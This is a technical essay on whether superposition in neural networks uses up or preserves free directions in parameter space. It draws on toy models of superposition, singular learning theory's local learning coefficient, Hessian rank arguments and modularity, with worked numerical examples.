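# Whether superposition uses up or preserves degenerate directions in neural network parameter space

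## Superposition, sparse features and free parameter directions

A neural network can represent more features, or properties of its inputs, than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. It also usually has many degenerate, or free, directions in parameter space, along which its parameters can change without changing its outputs. Representing another feature might use up some of this freedom, because it adds a constraint on the parameters. Or it might use up almost none, if the features occur together so rarely that interference between them causes little error. This matters for interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained network computes, because some interpretability methods start from the free directions and others from the superposed features.

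### Features that share dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of m numbers, the layer's activation vector, which is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a language model has only thousands of dimensions per layer but seems to represent millions of concepts, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. They can be nearly perpendicular, though, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

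In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network in which superposition can be observed directly. The input x is a list of d feature values. A matrix W with m rows and d columns compresses it to m hidden numbers, with m smaller than d, and the transpose Wᵀ expands them back to d. The network then adds a bias b to each output and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training minimises the squared difference between this output and x, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The experimenter supplies the features in this network, whereas researchers have to estimate them in a trained language model.

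A feature's firing probability p is the share of inputs on which it is active, and a sparse feature has a small p. The co-activation probability q of two features is the share of inputs on which both are active. If the two features are independent and have the same p, then q = p².

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, which has two features and one hidden dimension, for features whose value is either 0 or 1. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, the hidden number is 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into the correct outputs, 1 and 0. If only the second is active, the hidden number is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1, which is also correct. If both are active, the hidden number is 0, the same as for an empty input, so the network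 wrongly outputs 0 for both features. Each output is then off by 1, so the expected squared error is 2q, where q is the probability that both features are active, or 2p² if the features are independent and each is active with probability p.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and always output 0 for the second. The loss is then p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the loss with sharing is 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller than 0.01.

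Interference is the error an active feature causes in the readout of another feature whose direction overlaps with its own. In the example, the two directions are opposite, so one feature firing alone pushes the other's readout below zero, where the ReLU removes the error. Directions less than 90 degrees apart give positive interference. Levine draws five directions spaced evenly in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours fire together at full strength, each has a readout of 1.31 instead of 1. When only one fires, a slightly negative bias can remove the false reading in its neighbour.

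All this depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the two-feature code explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear version of the toy model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. When they trained a ReLU model with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions on dense features, it learned the linear solution, representing the five most important features at right angles and dropping the rest. As the features grew sparser, trained models represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above.

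Sparsity changes how much each kind of input contributes to the average loss. If each of d features is active independently with probability p, a particular set of k features will be the only active ones with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ᵏ. As p shrinks, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the average, so interference between two active features adds little to the total. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what generalises from their toy models to real networks.

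### Free directions, and how to count them

A free direction is a change of parameters that leaves the loss, or the network's outputs, unchanged. A pinned parameter is one that cannot change without raising the loss. Some free directions come from the architecture. For example, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes nothing downstream. In the toy model, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, so with two or more hidden dimensions, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the output unchanged.

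Free directions that every solution shares can't distinguish one solution from another. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls the generic symmetries "kind of boring" and says the interesting free directions are those that differ between solutions. In the two-feature model, for example, if the hidden dimension represents only the first feature and the second bias is −0.5, the second output is zero on every input. It stays zero if the bias moves to −0.4 or −0.7, so the bias is free in this solution, though it need not be in another.

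*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a simple example with three parameters and the loss L = w₁². The loss is at its minimum whenever w₁ is zero, so w₂ and w₃ are free to take any value and the set of minima is a plane.

However, checking directions one at a time can be misleading. For L = w₁²w₂² at the origin, moving either parameter alone leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it, so the minima form a cross rather than a plane. Bushnaq and colleagues count one effective parameter here, whereas counting both directions as free would give zero.

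Volume handles both cases. Let the loss tolerance ε be the rise in loss below which two parameter settings count as equally good. The low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of parameter space near a solution where the loss is within ε of that solution's loss. For L = w₁², the tolerance keeps w₁ between −√ε and √ε but doesn't limit w₂ and w₃. If these range over a patch of area A, then V(ε) = 2A√ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume ten times smaller. A second pinned parameter, with its own squared term, would make the volume ten times smaller again, while another free parameter would not change the ratio.

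The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this rate of shrinkage:

λ = the limit, as ε → 0, of d log V(ε) / d log ε.

Up to logarithmic factors, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, so a lower λ means a more degenerate solution. The exponent λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same function. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau and colleagues introduced the local version, which describes one solution at a time.

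When the loss is locally quadratic, λ is half the number of pinned parameters. Suppose that near the solution the loss is a₁w₁² + … + aₖwₖ², with every coefficient positive, so that w₁ to wₖ are pinned and the other parameters are free. The region within tolerance ε is an ellipsoid in the k pinned parameters, with half-widths √(ε/aᵢ). Its volume is proportional to ε to the power k/2, so λ = k/2, or N/2 if all N parameters are pinned. Murfet's example in the AXRP interview has ten parameters and a sum of eight squares, which leaves two free directions and gives λ = 8/2 = 4.

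The coefficients aᵢ affect the volume but not λ. If moving a parameter raises the loss by a millionth of the squared distance moved, that parameter still contributes as much to λ as one whose coefficient is 1.

The effective parameter count is 2λ, which in simple cases equals the number of pinned parameters. The name fits Watanabe's result, cited by Bushnaq and colleagues, that 2λ should replace the raw parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion (a standard formula for choosing between statistical models) when different parameter settings give the same function.

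Curvature, the rate at which the loss rises to second order along a direction, gives a cruder count of effective parameters. When the loss is a sum of squares, the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, equals the number of pinned parameters. For other losses, the rank can differ from the effective parameter count. If L = w⁴ for a single parameter w, the curvature at the minimum is zero, but w is not free. The region where L ≤ ε has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 and the effective parameter count is one half.

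### The count depends on the tolerance

In the limit of zero tolerance, λ depends on every squared term, however small. A real network is trained for a finite time on finite data, and some of its detail is noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore drop the limit and define λ(ε) as the same rate at a chosen tolerance ε. They illustrate this with the one-parameter loss L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small.

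The quartic term dominates far from zero, where the parameter counts as a half, and the quadratic term dominates close to zero, where it counts as one. The two terms are equal when c²w² = w⁴, which gives w = c. Each term is then c⁴, so the change comes at a tolerance of about c⁴. The paper's value of c^(1/4) is a slip that, with c = 0.1, would put the change at 0.56 instead of 0.0001. Its volume for small ε should also be 2√ε/c, with c rather than c² in the denominator.

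For c = 0.1, solving L = ε for w and taking the rate of change gives these values:

| Loss tolerance ε | Range of w within the tolerance | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | ±0.079 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | ±0.010 | 0.99 |

The network is the same in every row, but its effective parameter count is about half if we accept a rise in loss of 0.01 and one if we accept only a millionth. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose ε is an open problem. They suggest choosing it to suit the purpose. For several networks trained on one task from different random starts, for example, the tolerance might match the variance between them. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, is more sceptical of the whole framework and argues that finite-size effects and high dimensionality limit how far singular learning theory applies to real networks. If he is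 right, the value of λ in the limit may be a poor guide to a trained network, and we have to measure the behaviour at realistic tolerances instead.

One also has to decide which loss to use. Two different functions can have the same average training loss. With equally frequent and equally important features, the toy model loses as much by storing only the first as by storing only the second, though the outputs differ. A second difficulty is that λ is well defined only at a local minimum, and training often stops short of one. Bushnaq and colleagues get round both with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between a changed network's outputs and those of the original:

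L_B(θ) = the average over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Here θ* is the original parameters and θ the changed ones. The behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so θ* is always a minimum, and any other setting with zero loss gives the same outputs on every input included in the average. Matching outputs is a stricter test than matching training loss, and it yields an equal or higher learning coefficient. Their effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at tolerance ε.

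### Why degenerate solutions should have an advantage

Degeneracy would be a curiosity if it had no bearing on which solutions a learner ends up with. In Bayesian learning it does. A Bayesian learner starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and, after n samples, weights each setting by exp(−n × loss), where the loss is the average negative log-probability that the setting gives to the data. Around a solution with loss L, settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight. What survives is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n to the power −λ. The negative logarithm of the surviving probability is the free energy of the region. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

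n·loss + λ·log n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply this formula to the toy model. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with lower λ is more probable, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for the simpler solution. Having two fewer pinned parameters lowers λ by 1, which multiplies a solution's odds by the number of samples, n. With 10,000 samples, the more degenerate solution is favored 10,000 to 1.

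But the loss term grows in proportion to n, while the degeneracy term grows only with log n. If the less degenerate solution has a loss lower by 0.001 per sample, then by the same formula it overtakes the more degenerate one after about 9,100 samples. Any degeneracy lost to superposition therefore has to be weighed against the reduction in loss, which can be large for sparse features.

All of this concerns Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, note that one can often approximate noisy gradient descent as a kind of Bayesian sampling, but they separate the question of which solution has the statistical advantage from that of when training moves between solutions. Murfet also says in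 the AXRP interview that there is no rigorous justification yet for going from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. The free energy formula is a reason to expect training to favour degenerate solutions, but it is far from a proof.

### Where the question came from

The question arose from an attempt to use this preference. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that, other things equal, a network of weakly interacting modules has more free directions than a less modular one, so a bias towards degeneracy would also favour modularity. They acknowledged that real networks might have no low-loss modular solutions. In May 2024 Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the work, published a post on this argument and a resulting method, the Local Interaction Basis. The method expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, leaving out directions that do not affect later computation. In toy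 models, it found sparser and more interpretable structure. On the small language model GPT2-small, it did not improve sparsity over a standard baseline and found no interpretable modules. The derivation had deliberately assumed no superposition, and the post identified this as the assumption to relax.

Charlie Steiner commented on the post that he had not really thought before about "the tension between SLT and superposition" (SLT is singular learning theory). He saw no contradiction in a network whose weights need fewer directions than are available while its activations need more. But he thought that if both are true, the network's relationship to its data has to be "quite special (and potentially fragile)".

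Modular networks were supposed to be favoured because their parameters have many free directions. If each extra feature constrains parameters of its own, superposition uses up some of those directions and may undo the advantage. The advantage may survive if the features seldom fire together, because moving those parameters could then raise the loss by less than any sensible tolerance. Sparsity is the obvious candidate for the special relationship Steiner had in mind. It would be fragile in his sense, since moving the same parameters would raise the loss more if the data shifted so that the features fired together more often.

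## The argument that each added feature uses up free directions

Each feature that influences a network's outputs adds another way for parameter changes to alter those outputs, so a network with more features should have fewer free directions. This intuition underlies the view that superposition uses up free directions. We can count these directions using the curvature of the loss.

### Curvature and independent gradients

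Take a network with one output f(x) and N parameters. Let gᵢ(x) be the derivative of f(x) with respect to parameter i, which is the rate at which the output on input x changes as that parameter changes. Each gᵢ is itself a function of the input, a gradient function. If we change the parameters by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the output on x changes by about δ₁g₁(x) + δ₂g₂(x) + …. The behavioural loss is the average of the square of this change, and multiplying out the square gives

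L_B ≈ the sum over all i and j of δᵢδⱼ × (the average over inputs of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)).

So the Hessian is twice the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of gᵢgⱼ. This average is the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ, so the matrix is a Gram matrix, and its rank equals the number of linearly independent functions among the gᵢ. The loss has no curvature in the direction (δ₁, δ₂, …) if δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … is zero on every input, and it curves upwards in every other direction.

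For example, let f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, where the features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The gradient functions with respect to a and b are x₁ and x₂. If the two features always occur together, these functions are identical on the data, so the rank is 1 and we can raise a and lower b by the same amount without changing any output. If each feature also occurs alone, the rank is 2 and no free direction is left.

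Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, arrives at the same matrix geometrically. In an N-dimensional parameter space, the parameter settings that give a fixed output on one training input normally form a surface of N − 1 dimensions. Each further input normally removes another dimension, so k inputs leave a surface of N − k dimensions. The surface can have more dimensions than this only if the gradients for different inputs are linearly dependent, and it never has more than N minus the rank of the Hessian.

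For an ordinary training loss, the argument requires a squared error and a perfect fit. Differentiating (f(x) − y)² twice produces a second term, the error f(x) − y times the second derivative of f. In general, we can drop this term only if the error is zero on every input. The behavioural loss does not require a perfect fit to the data, because it is always zero at the original parameters.

The rank is a lower bound on the effective parameter count. A direction without curvature may still raise the loss at higher order, as in L = w⁴, so there may be fewer free directions than N minus the rank, but not more. Any feature that adds an independent gradient function therefore raises this lower bound by one.

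Hebbar also proposes a reason why added features should use up free directions. If a layer discards the information that distinguishes two inputs, they have the same activations from that layer on and the same gradients for every later parameter. This makes linear dependence among the gradients more likely. A layer that represents more features keeps more inputs distinct, so we should expect fewer of these matching gradients. Hebbar presents this as a strong tendency, not a theorem. In Hebbar's early experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the solution surface was a poor predictor of which solution training found.

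### Three sources of freedom in a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the Gram matrix to the weights between two layers. A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum it receives, before the ReLU. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from activation j in the first layer to neuron i in the second is the sensitivity of the output to preactivation i times the value of activation j. The sensitivities to all the preactivations make up the Jacobian. If either the activations or the Jacobians are linearly dependent across the data, these derivatives will be too.

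Suppose the m activations in a layer satisfy a linear relation on every input, for example that the third always equals the sum of the first two. Then adding any amount to a next-layer neuron's weight on the third activation, and subtracting the same amount from its weights on the first two, leaves its preactivation unchanged. This holds separately for each of the m′ neurons in the next layer, so each independent relation gives m′ free directions. If the activations span only r of the m dimensions, there are m − r independent relations and therefore (m − r)m′ free directions.

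Adding features removes this freedom. In a layer of width 100 that feeds another of width 100, activations spanning 30 dimensions leave 7,000 of the 10,000 directions in weight space free. A new feature outside those 30 dimensions raises the span to 31 and removes 100 free directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the directions outside the span of the features in the toy model inert, because the readout matrix Wᵀ maps them to zero. Storing a feature in an inert direction makes that direction active.

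Real activations seldom satisfy such a relation exactly, so Bushnaq and colleagues count a direction of the layer as unused at loss tolerance ε if the root-mean-square activation along it is below about √ε. The weights on an unused direction are free only on the training data, since other inputs might activate that direction and make its weights matter. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, reduces this effect by removing weights that serve no purpose.

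**Dependent Jacobians.** Free directions also arise when some combination of the next layer's preactivations never affects the output, because weight changes that alter only that combination have no effect either. Each such combination gives m directions without curvature, one for each activation in the earlier layer. A feature that affects later computation through a new combination of preactivations removes m of these directions.

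Unlike directions from dependent activations, these may leave the loss unchanged only to second order. Suppose a neuron squares its preactivation, and the preactivation is zero on every input. Moving an incoming weight by δ changes the output in proportion to δ² and the loss in proportion to δ⁴, so the weight isn't free even though the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction.

Some directions appear in both counts, so adding the counts would include those directions twice. If the activations span r dimensions and the Jacobians span s, their products span at most rs dimensions, so at most rs of the mm′ weights have independent gradient functions. With r = s = 30 in the layer of width 100, the limit is 900 out of 10,000. One more feature that needs a new dimension on both sides raises the limit by 61, to 31 × 31 = 961. A feature that takes both spans from 99 to 100 raises it by 199. By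 this count, later features can use up more free directions than earlier ones.

Two ReLU neurons are synchronised if they are on for exactly the same inputs. Both pass their preactivations through unchanged on those inputs and output zero on all others. We can therefore add a small positive multiple of one neuron's incoming weights to the other's and keep the network's output the same by adjusting the outgoing weights. A block of k synchronised neurons gives k² free directions, of which k are the rescalings that every ReLU neuron allows and the rest come from mixing different neurons.

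A layer's 100 neurons give 10,000 free directions if they form one block, 1,000 if they form ten blocks of ten, and 100 if they all have different firing patterns. These figures assume that the incoming weight matrix has full rank. Otherwise, the counts above already include some of these directions, and a block adds only the square of the number of dimensions its preactivations span. Transformer attention heads behave similarly. Two heads of dimension 64 that always attend to the same positions have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions beyond those that every pair of heads has.

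A layer whose neurons all switch on and off together is effectively linear, and a linear readout can't separate the two sparse features that share a dimension in the toy model. Computing with superposed features therefore requires neurons with different firing patterns. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how this can work for the logical AND, which is true when two features are both active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and switches on if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both members of a pair then gives the AND of that pair, with a small error. Because the subsets differ, the firing patterns generally differ too, so few of the free directions that come from synchronised neurons remain, apart from the rescalings.

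Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect these three sources to account for all the degeneracy in real networks. So the count of free directions for one layer can fall to zero while the network as a whole still has others.

### The parameters needed to compute a feature

A second argument counts the bits that the parameters must contain, rather than measuring curvature. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a fixed architecture that can carry out any task in some family, depending on its parameters. In one family, the network receives d features, each active or inactive, and has to output them in a particular order. There are d! possible orders, and each setting of the parameters can implement only one of them. For almost every order, the parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(d!) bits. That comes to about 8.5 bits per feature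 for 1,000 features and 18.5 for a million.

In another family, each of d outputs is the AND of a chosen pair of inputs. Specifying the pairs also takes a number of bits proportional to d log d. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to d log d. With a fixed number of square weight matrices, the width must then grow at least in proportion to √(d log d), so a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

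Sparsity doesn't remove this requirement, because the bounds hold even when no input has more than two active features. They also hold if the network gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. Adler and Shavit give an explicit construction that comes close to these bounds, with about √d × log d neurons and d × log² d parameters.

The number of features a layer can compute grows only about as fast as the number of its weights. Storing features requires far less, since a width on the order of log d is enough for d nearly perpendicular directions. The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses more weights per feature than Adler and Shavit's, but it works for deep, sparse logical circuits. It lets a network of width m emulate a circuit with about m^1.5 features per layer. This is more than m, but each feature takes roughly √m weights.

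The same limit appears for computations more complicated than an AND. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) embed many small neural networks in one large network, assuming that only a few are active on any input. They conclude that the number that fits depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons, because the large network needs enough bits to specify every operation it performs. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an error in how they propagated noise between layers, but reaches the same conclusion. If the large network has width m, each small one has width c, and z of them are active at once, then about m²/(z²c²) small networks fit, up to logarithmic factors.

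The sequel also explains why a small network adds noise even when it is inactive. Its activations are near zero, but errors from the previous layer still pass through its weights and reach neurons that the active networks share. The noise therefore grows with the total number of small networks, active or not. This is the best reason to doubt that sparsity alone preserves free directions, since the weights that compute sparse features share the same matrix on every input, even though the features may seldom be active together.

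Volume partly links these bounds on bits to free directions, which are dimensions of parameter space. No parameter setting can implement two different orders, so the d! tasks must divide the parameter space among them. If that space has a fixed size, each task occupies on average at most 1/d! of it. Each additional feature that the network must be able to compute sharply lowers this maximum. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 features, for example, divides it by 1,001.

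But the volume can shrink without any loss of free directions. If a parameter that was already constrained has to take a more precise value, the volume shrinks but λ stays the same. Adler and Shavit can convert a number of bits into a number of parameters only by assuming that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. With unlimited precision, a single parameter could hold all the bits.

The bounds also matter less for a network with spare parameters. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can order a million features using a small fraction of its bits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a trained toy model that computes ANDs of pairs of features and doesn't approach Adler and Shavit's limits, because its designers restricted the neurons but allowed it many parameters. Adler and Shavit caution that their results concern logical functions of very sparse inputs. Their sharpest bounds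 also depend on the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter and the network may make errors, the bound for ANDs falls from about d log d bits to about d.

Not every feature that a researcher can read from a layer uses up free directions. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. But it means that a layer can have far more readable features than features whose computation has fixed any parameters. A feature that later layers ignore also preserves the free directions that come from dependent Jacobians.

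### Gradient functions are not features

The rank of the Hessian counts independent gradient functions, which are not necessarily features. In the example f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, the gradient functions were the two features. In a network with several layers, a gradient function is the product of an activation and a sensitivity, and there is no general reason to expect it to match a property of the input that the network represents. If we define features as independent gradient functions, then more features leave fewer directions without curvature by definition, which tells us nothing about superposition.

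Spencer Becker-Kahn made a related objection in the comments on Hebbar's post. He argued that unless "information loss" has its own definition, it is nearly another name for low rank. He added that the calculus involved applies to almost any smooth function, so it would be surprising if it led by itself to a substantial conclusion about deep learning. The analysis of activations and firing patterns partly addresses his objection because it uses the structure of a layer, but it does not establish how many independent gradient functions an interpretable feature adds.

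An added feature can use up no free directions, as the toy model with two features and one hidden dimension shows. Its four parameters are the weights w₁ and w₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂. Let W = [1, −1], so that both features share the dimension, and set both biases to −0.1 to keep the readouts away from the corner of the ReLU. The first output is positive only when the first feature is active alone, and it then equals w₁² + b₁ = 0.9. The second is positive only when the second feature is active alone, and it then equals w₂² + b₂ = 0.9. Keeping the network's behaviour the same means keeping both values fixed. That leaves two free directions, because each weight can change if its bias changes to compensate.

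The network also has two free directions when it represents only the first feature, with W = [1, 0], b₁ = −0.1 and b₂ = −0.5. One is b₂, as before. The first output is w₁² + b₁ if the first feature is active alone and w₁² + w₁w₂ + b₁ if both are active. Keeping both values fixed requires w₂ to stay at zero, but w₁ and b₁ can change together as long as w₁² + b₁ stays constant, which gives the second free direction.

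Representing the second feature uses up no free directions here, even though it puts the network into superposition, because w₂ is fixed whether or not the network represents that feature. If the network ignores the feature, w₂ must be zero, since otherwise the feature would affect the first output.

This tie depends on inputs where both features are active, because only those inputs fix w₂ in the one-feature solution. If the features are never active together, w₂ can move freely over a range around zero, so the one-feature solution has three free directions, and representing the second feature uses up one of them. The same happens if the features are active together so rarely that the resulting error is below the tolerance, while each feature alone still matters. In this model, making the features sparser can therefore cause representing the second feature to use up a free direction.

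### Where the count stops

A more general objection is that the activations of a layer of width m can span at most m dimensions. Once m features with independent directions are in use, the activations span the whole layer, and no free directions that come from linearly dependent activations remain. Superposition by definition begins only with feature m + 1, so the features that put the layer into superposition can't remove any more free directions of this kind.

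The same is true of the Jacobians, which can't span more than m′ dimensions. For two layers of width 100, suppose that each new feature adds one dimension to both spans for as long as there is room:

| Features | Dimensions spanned | Most weights with independent gradients | Fewest directions without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
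| 101 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |

By this count, added features use up free directions only before superposition begins. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained on dense features fits this pattern, since it filled all five hidden dimensions without superposition.

Capacity, a standard measure of how features share a layer, has the same upper limit. Shi and colleagues give the capacity of feature i as ‖wᵢ‖⁴ divided by the sum over j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)², where wᵢ is the feature's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has capacity 1, and two equally long features in opposite directions have capacity ½ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the rank of W. Once they reach the number of hidden dimensions, a further feature can gain capacity only if others lose it. Ivanov and colleagues show that the features in the toy model then form tight frames, which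 cover all the directions of a subspace equally.

The objection has exceptions. A layer can have superposition in some of its dimensions and leave others empty, so packing a fixed set of features into fewer dimensions could even create free directions. Also, with a nonzero tolerance ε, directions whose activations are smaller than √ε count as free, and features beyond the first m can strengthen those activations until the directions count as used. The layer still can't use more than m dimensions, but it may take more than m features to use them all.

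More importantly, the table gives only the minimum number of directions without curvature that the two spans guarantee. There may be many more, and features in superposition can remove those. Suppose two layers of width 2 are joined by four weights, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation j to neuron i. Feature A has direction (1, 0), and when it fires the output depends only on the first neuron, so only W₁₁ matters on those inputs. Feature B has direction (0, 1), and when it fires the output depends only on the second neuron, so only W₂₂ matters. If A and B never fire together, W₁₂ and W₂₁ are free, even though the activations and the Jacobians each span both dimensions.

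We now add a third feature, C, with direction (1, 1), and assume that when it fires, the output depends on the sum of the two preactivations, which contains all four weights. Because W₁₁ and W₂₂ are already fixed, W₁₂ can now increase only if W₂₁ decreases by the same amount. Adding C has put the layer into superposition and used up one free direction, although the spans were already full.

In the layers of width 100, a hundred features like A and B would fix only 100 of the 10,000 weights, and features in superposition could then fix up to 9,900 more. So despite the objection, a narrower form of the argument holds. The extra features can use up the freedom of individual weights, and the limit is the number of weights instead of the number of dimensions. This agrees with the capacity bounds, in which the number of computed features can exceed the width but grows no faster than the number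 of weights.

The extra features can constrain those weights only weakly. Suppose that A and B sometimes fire together, and that each neuron feeds its own output and is on only when its own feature is active. Then W₁₂ and W₂₁ matter only on inputs where both features fire. If these inputs are a share q of the total, moving one of the weights by δ changes an output by δ on that share, so the behavioural loss rises by qδ². For independent features that are each active 1% of the time, q is 0.0001, and moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by one millionth. The weight still counts as fully constrained in the Hessian's rank, because rank depends only on whether curvature is zero, not on how large it is.

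## The argument that sparse features leave directions free

The Hessian's rank counts a weight as constrained even if it matters only when two rare features fire together, but a modest change to that weight can keep the loss within tolerance. The argument that superposition preserves free directions generalises from this case. Each added feature brings new constraints, but if the features are sparse, the constraints between them may be too weak to remove much low-loss volume.

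### Free directions that interact

Two directions can each be free without being free together, as in the cross-shaped landscape L = w₁²w₂². Bushnaq and colleagues call such directions interacting, because moving along one can stop the other from being free. Together they give only one degree of freedom.

Calculating the volume gives the same count. The loss is within ε when the product w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, this region has an area of 2√ε(2 + ln(1/ε)). In a worked example, *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) shows that the volume of the region where |xy| < ε shrinks like ε·|log ε|, and replacing ε with √ε gives the present case. Apart from the logarithm, the area shrinks like √ε, so λ is ½ and the effective parameter count is one.

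The logarithm still matters at realistic tolerances. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the area is 0.032, compared with 0.004 for L = w₁² on the same square. So two interacting free directions can give about eight times as much volume as one free direction and one pinned parameter, even though λ is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues add that in some loss landscapes, two free directions give a fractional number of degrees of freedom between one and two.

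A small network can produce this kind of loss. One module computes the activation v = a·x₁, which does not affect that module's own output. A connection of strength w passes v to a second module, which multiplies it by b and adds the result to its output. If x₁ is 1 on every input, and a and b are both zero in the original network, the behavioural loss is (wab)². Changing a alone leaves the loss at zero because the second module multiplies v by zero, and changing b alone does the same because v itself is zero.

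With w = 1, this is the cross-shaped landscape again. With w = 0.001, the loss is at most a millionth for all a and b between −1 and 1, so at that tolerance both parameters can vary freely at the same time within that range. The connection still exists, but it's too weak for the value of one parameter to restrict the other.

### Why separate modules keep their freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues base their argument for modularity on this point. They take a network of two modules with separate inputs and separate outputs, and sort its parameters into those inside the first module, those inside the second, and those that connect the two. If the connecting parameters are all zero, the behavioural loss is L₁ + L₂, where each term depends on only one module's parameters.

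The total loss L₁ + L₂ is below ε whenever both terms are below ε/2, and only if both are below ε. So V(ε) lies between V₁(ε/2)V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)V₂(ε). Multiplying the volumes adds their exponents, so the network's learning coefficient is the sum of the modules' coefficients. If each of the two modules has 50 parameters, 20 of them free, the network has 40 free directions, as long as the connecting parameters stay at zero.

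Bushnaq and colleagues next let a few activations in the first module affect the second. A free direction in the first module is now guaranteed not to interact with the second module's free directions only if it leaves all of these mediating activations unchanged. They therefore add a penalty to L₁ for any change in a mediating activation, and count the first module's free directions under this stricter loss. Each mediating activation can reduce that count. In the small network above, v is a mediating activation, and the penalty fixes the value of a.

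They acknowledge that the argument is incomplete because it holds the connecting parameters fixed. It leaves out any free directions that varying those parameters might add, and how these would interact with the other free directions. They can therefore conclude that more modular networks have lower effective parameter counts other things being equal, but can't be confident that this holds overall. They know of no compelling reason to expect less modular networks to have an advantage that offsets this.

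If two layers of width 100 divide into two equal modules, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights between the layers connect different modules. With ten equal modules, 9,000 do. Keeping the modules separate may require holding these weights at zero, in which case modularity would fix far more weights than it frees.

Sparsity could extend the original argument to the connecting weights it left out. The previous section's weight between features A and B is one of these, and it is only weakly constrained if the two features rarely fire together. If we treat each feature as a small module, we would then expect sparse features to keep their own free directions and to leave many of the weights between them free as well. This is the best case that superposition preserves degenerate directions, since it covers the connecting weights too.

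### The discount for a weak connection

A weaker connection between modules constrains the mediating activation less. Let δ be the change in that activation, and let w be how strongly the second module depends on it. The change adds about w²δ² to the loss. If the loss can rise by at most ε, then δ can reach about √ε for a full-strength connection (w = 1) and about √ε/w for a weaker one.

Suppose the activation could otherwise change by about 1. A full-strength connection shrinks its range by a factor of √ε, and a connection of strength w by a factor of √ε/w. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors gives the share of the full constraint that remains:

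share kept = log(√ε/w) / log √ε = 1 − 2·log w / log ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the full-strength connection shrinks the range by a factor of 10³, and the weaker one, with w = 0.1, shrinks it by a factor of 10². The ratio of the exponents is 2/3, so the weaker connection keeps 2/3 of the constraint. At w = √ε = 0.001 it keeps none, and for smaller w the expression is negative, so the share counts as zero.

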